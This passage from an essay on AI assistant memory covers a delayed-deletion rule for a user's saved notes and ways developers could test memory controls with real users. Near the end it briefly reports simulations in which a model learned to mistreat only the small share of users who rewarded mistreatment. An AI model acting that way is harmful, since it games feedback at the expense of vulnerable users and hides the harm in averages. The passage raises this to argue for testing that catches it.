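In May, a user works out her reasons for staying in her job, and the assistant saves them. One night in June, after a dreadful day, she tells it to delete them because she is sick of hearing them. The next morning she wants them back. If the assistant had permanently deleted them that night, she couldn't recover them, but refusing would have meant overruling an adult about her own notes.

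The rule Lena chose earlier avoids both problems. When she asks the assistant to delete her reasons, it hides them and stops using them at once, but erases them only at noon the next day, after asking her again. The rule doesn't assume that her judgment is better in the morning, since she wrote the reasons at night too and might wake up still wanting them gone. It also doesn't cover her decision about the job, so if she asks for help with a resignation letter at midnight, the assistant should help. The drawback is that the company holds the notes for a few hours after she has asked it to delete them, so the delay should apply only to entries she has chosen.

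### Testing whether the controls serve people

A developer could start by showing users two unlabeled answers in random order, one written with memory and one without. Guo and colleagues blinded their 400 pairs in this way, but used AI judges. The users themselves should judge, because only they know whether a reminder was welcome. If each person judged one pair, the developer would need about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 55% to 45%.

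The two versions should differ only in memory, or only in the control under test. Guo and colleagues compared their full instructions with a version that kept the general advice on conversation but removed the rules about memory. For the same two models, the margin in favour of the full instructions fell from about 22 percentage points to 5.6 with one judge, and from about 20 to 7.5 with the other. Much of the apparent benefit of the memory rules may therefore have come from the general advice.

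Immediate ratings favour whatever is pleasant, so the developer should ask users to rate the memory controls again after four weeks. In a hypothetical example, 80% of users like one design on the first day but only 55% would still choose it four weeks later, while the figures for another design are 72% and 70%. A developer that looked only at the first ratings would pick the design that more people later reject. Before the second rating, the developer should show users what the assistant stored and which replies those entries changed. This is difficult when entries expire, because the developer would need a copy of what the assistant was supposed to forget. It could ask permission to keep a sealed copy, or remind users only of the type of entry.

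Regret also takes time to develop. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants about it after five days and found no significant difference between those whose assistant had memory and those whose assistant didn't. They also offered to delete participants' data after explaining what the study was about, and report deleting one person's. But nothing had yet happened to the information participants had shared. A user might regret mentioning her separation only when it comes up in front of a friend who is looking at her screen. A longer trial could record how often people delete, redact or correct entries, and ask why, since people can delete an entry because they regret sharing it or just to tidy up.

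Testing whether people understand a memory system would reveal controls that merely reassure them. The FENCE trial asked participants whether they understood what the system would remember. A developer could instead ask users to predict which entries the assistant will use to answer a question, then check their predictions. If a new display raises trust but doesn't make these predictions more accurate, it reassures people without improving their understanding.

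The developer could measure whether users can leave by paying a random group to export everything they want to take and then use a rival assistant for two weeks. It would record which tasks they could no longer do, how much they missed the old assistant and whether they went back. Some would return because the old assistant was better, and others because the export had left out something they needed. For companion apps, the developer could also test the emotional and technical help with leaving that Namvarpour and colleagues recommend.

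Averages over all users could hide serious harm to a few. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to mistreat only the 2% of users who rewarded mistreatment. In a trial of 1,000 people, that would be 20 people. The developer would need to recruit extra people who are lonely, ill or heavy users, and report their results separately. It would also need to follow up people who drop out. A survey of current customers leaves out everyone who quit because of what the assistant remembered, and people who feel unable to quit look loyal in the results.
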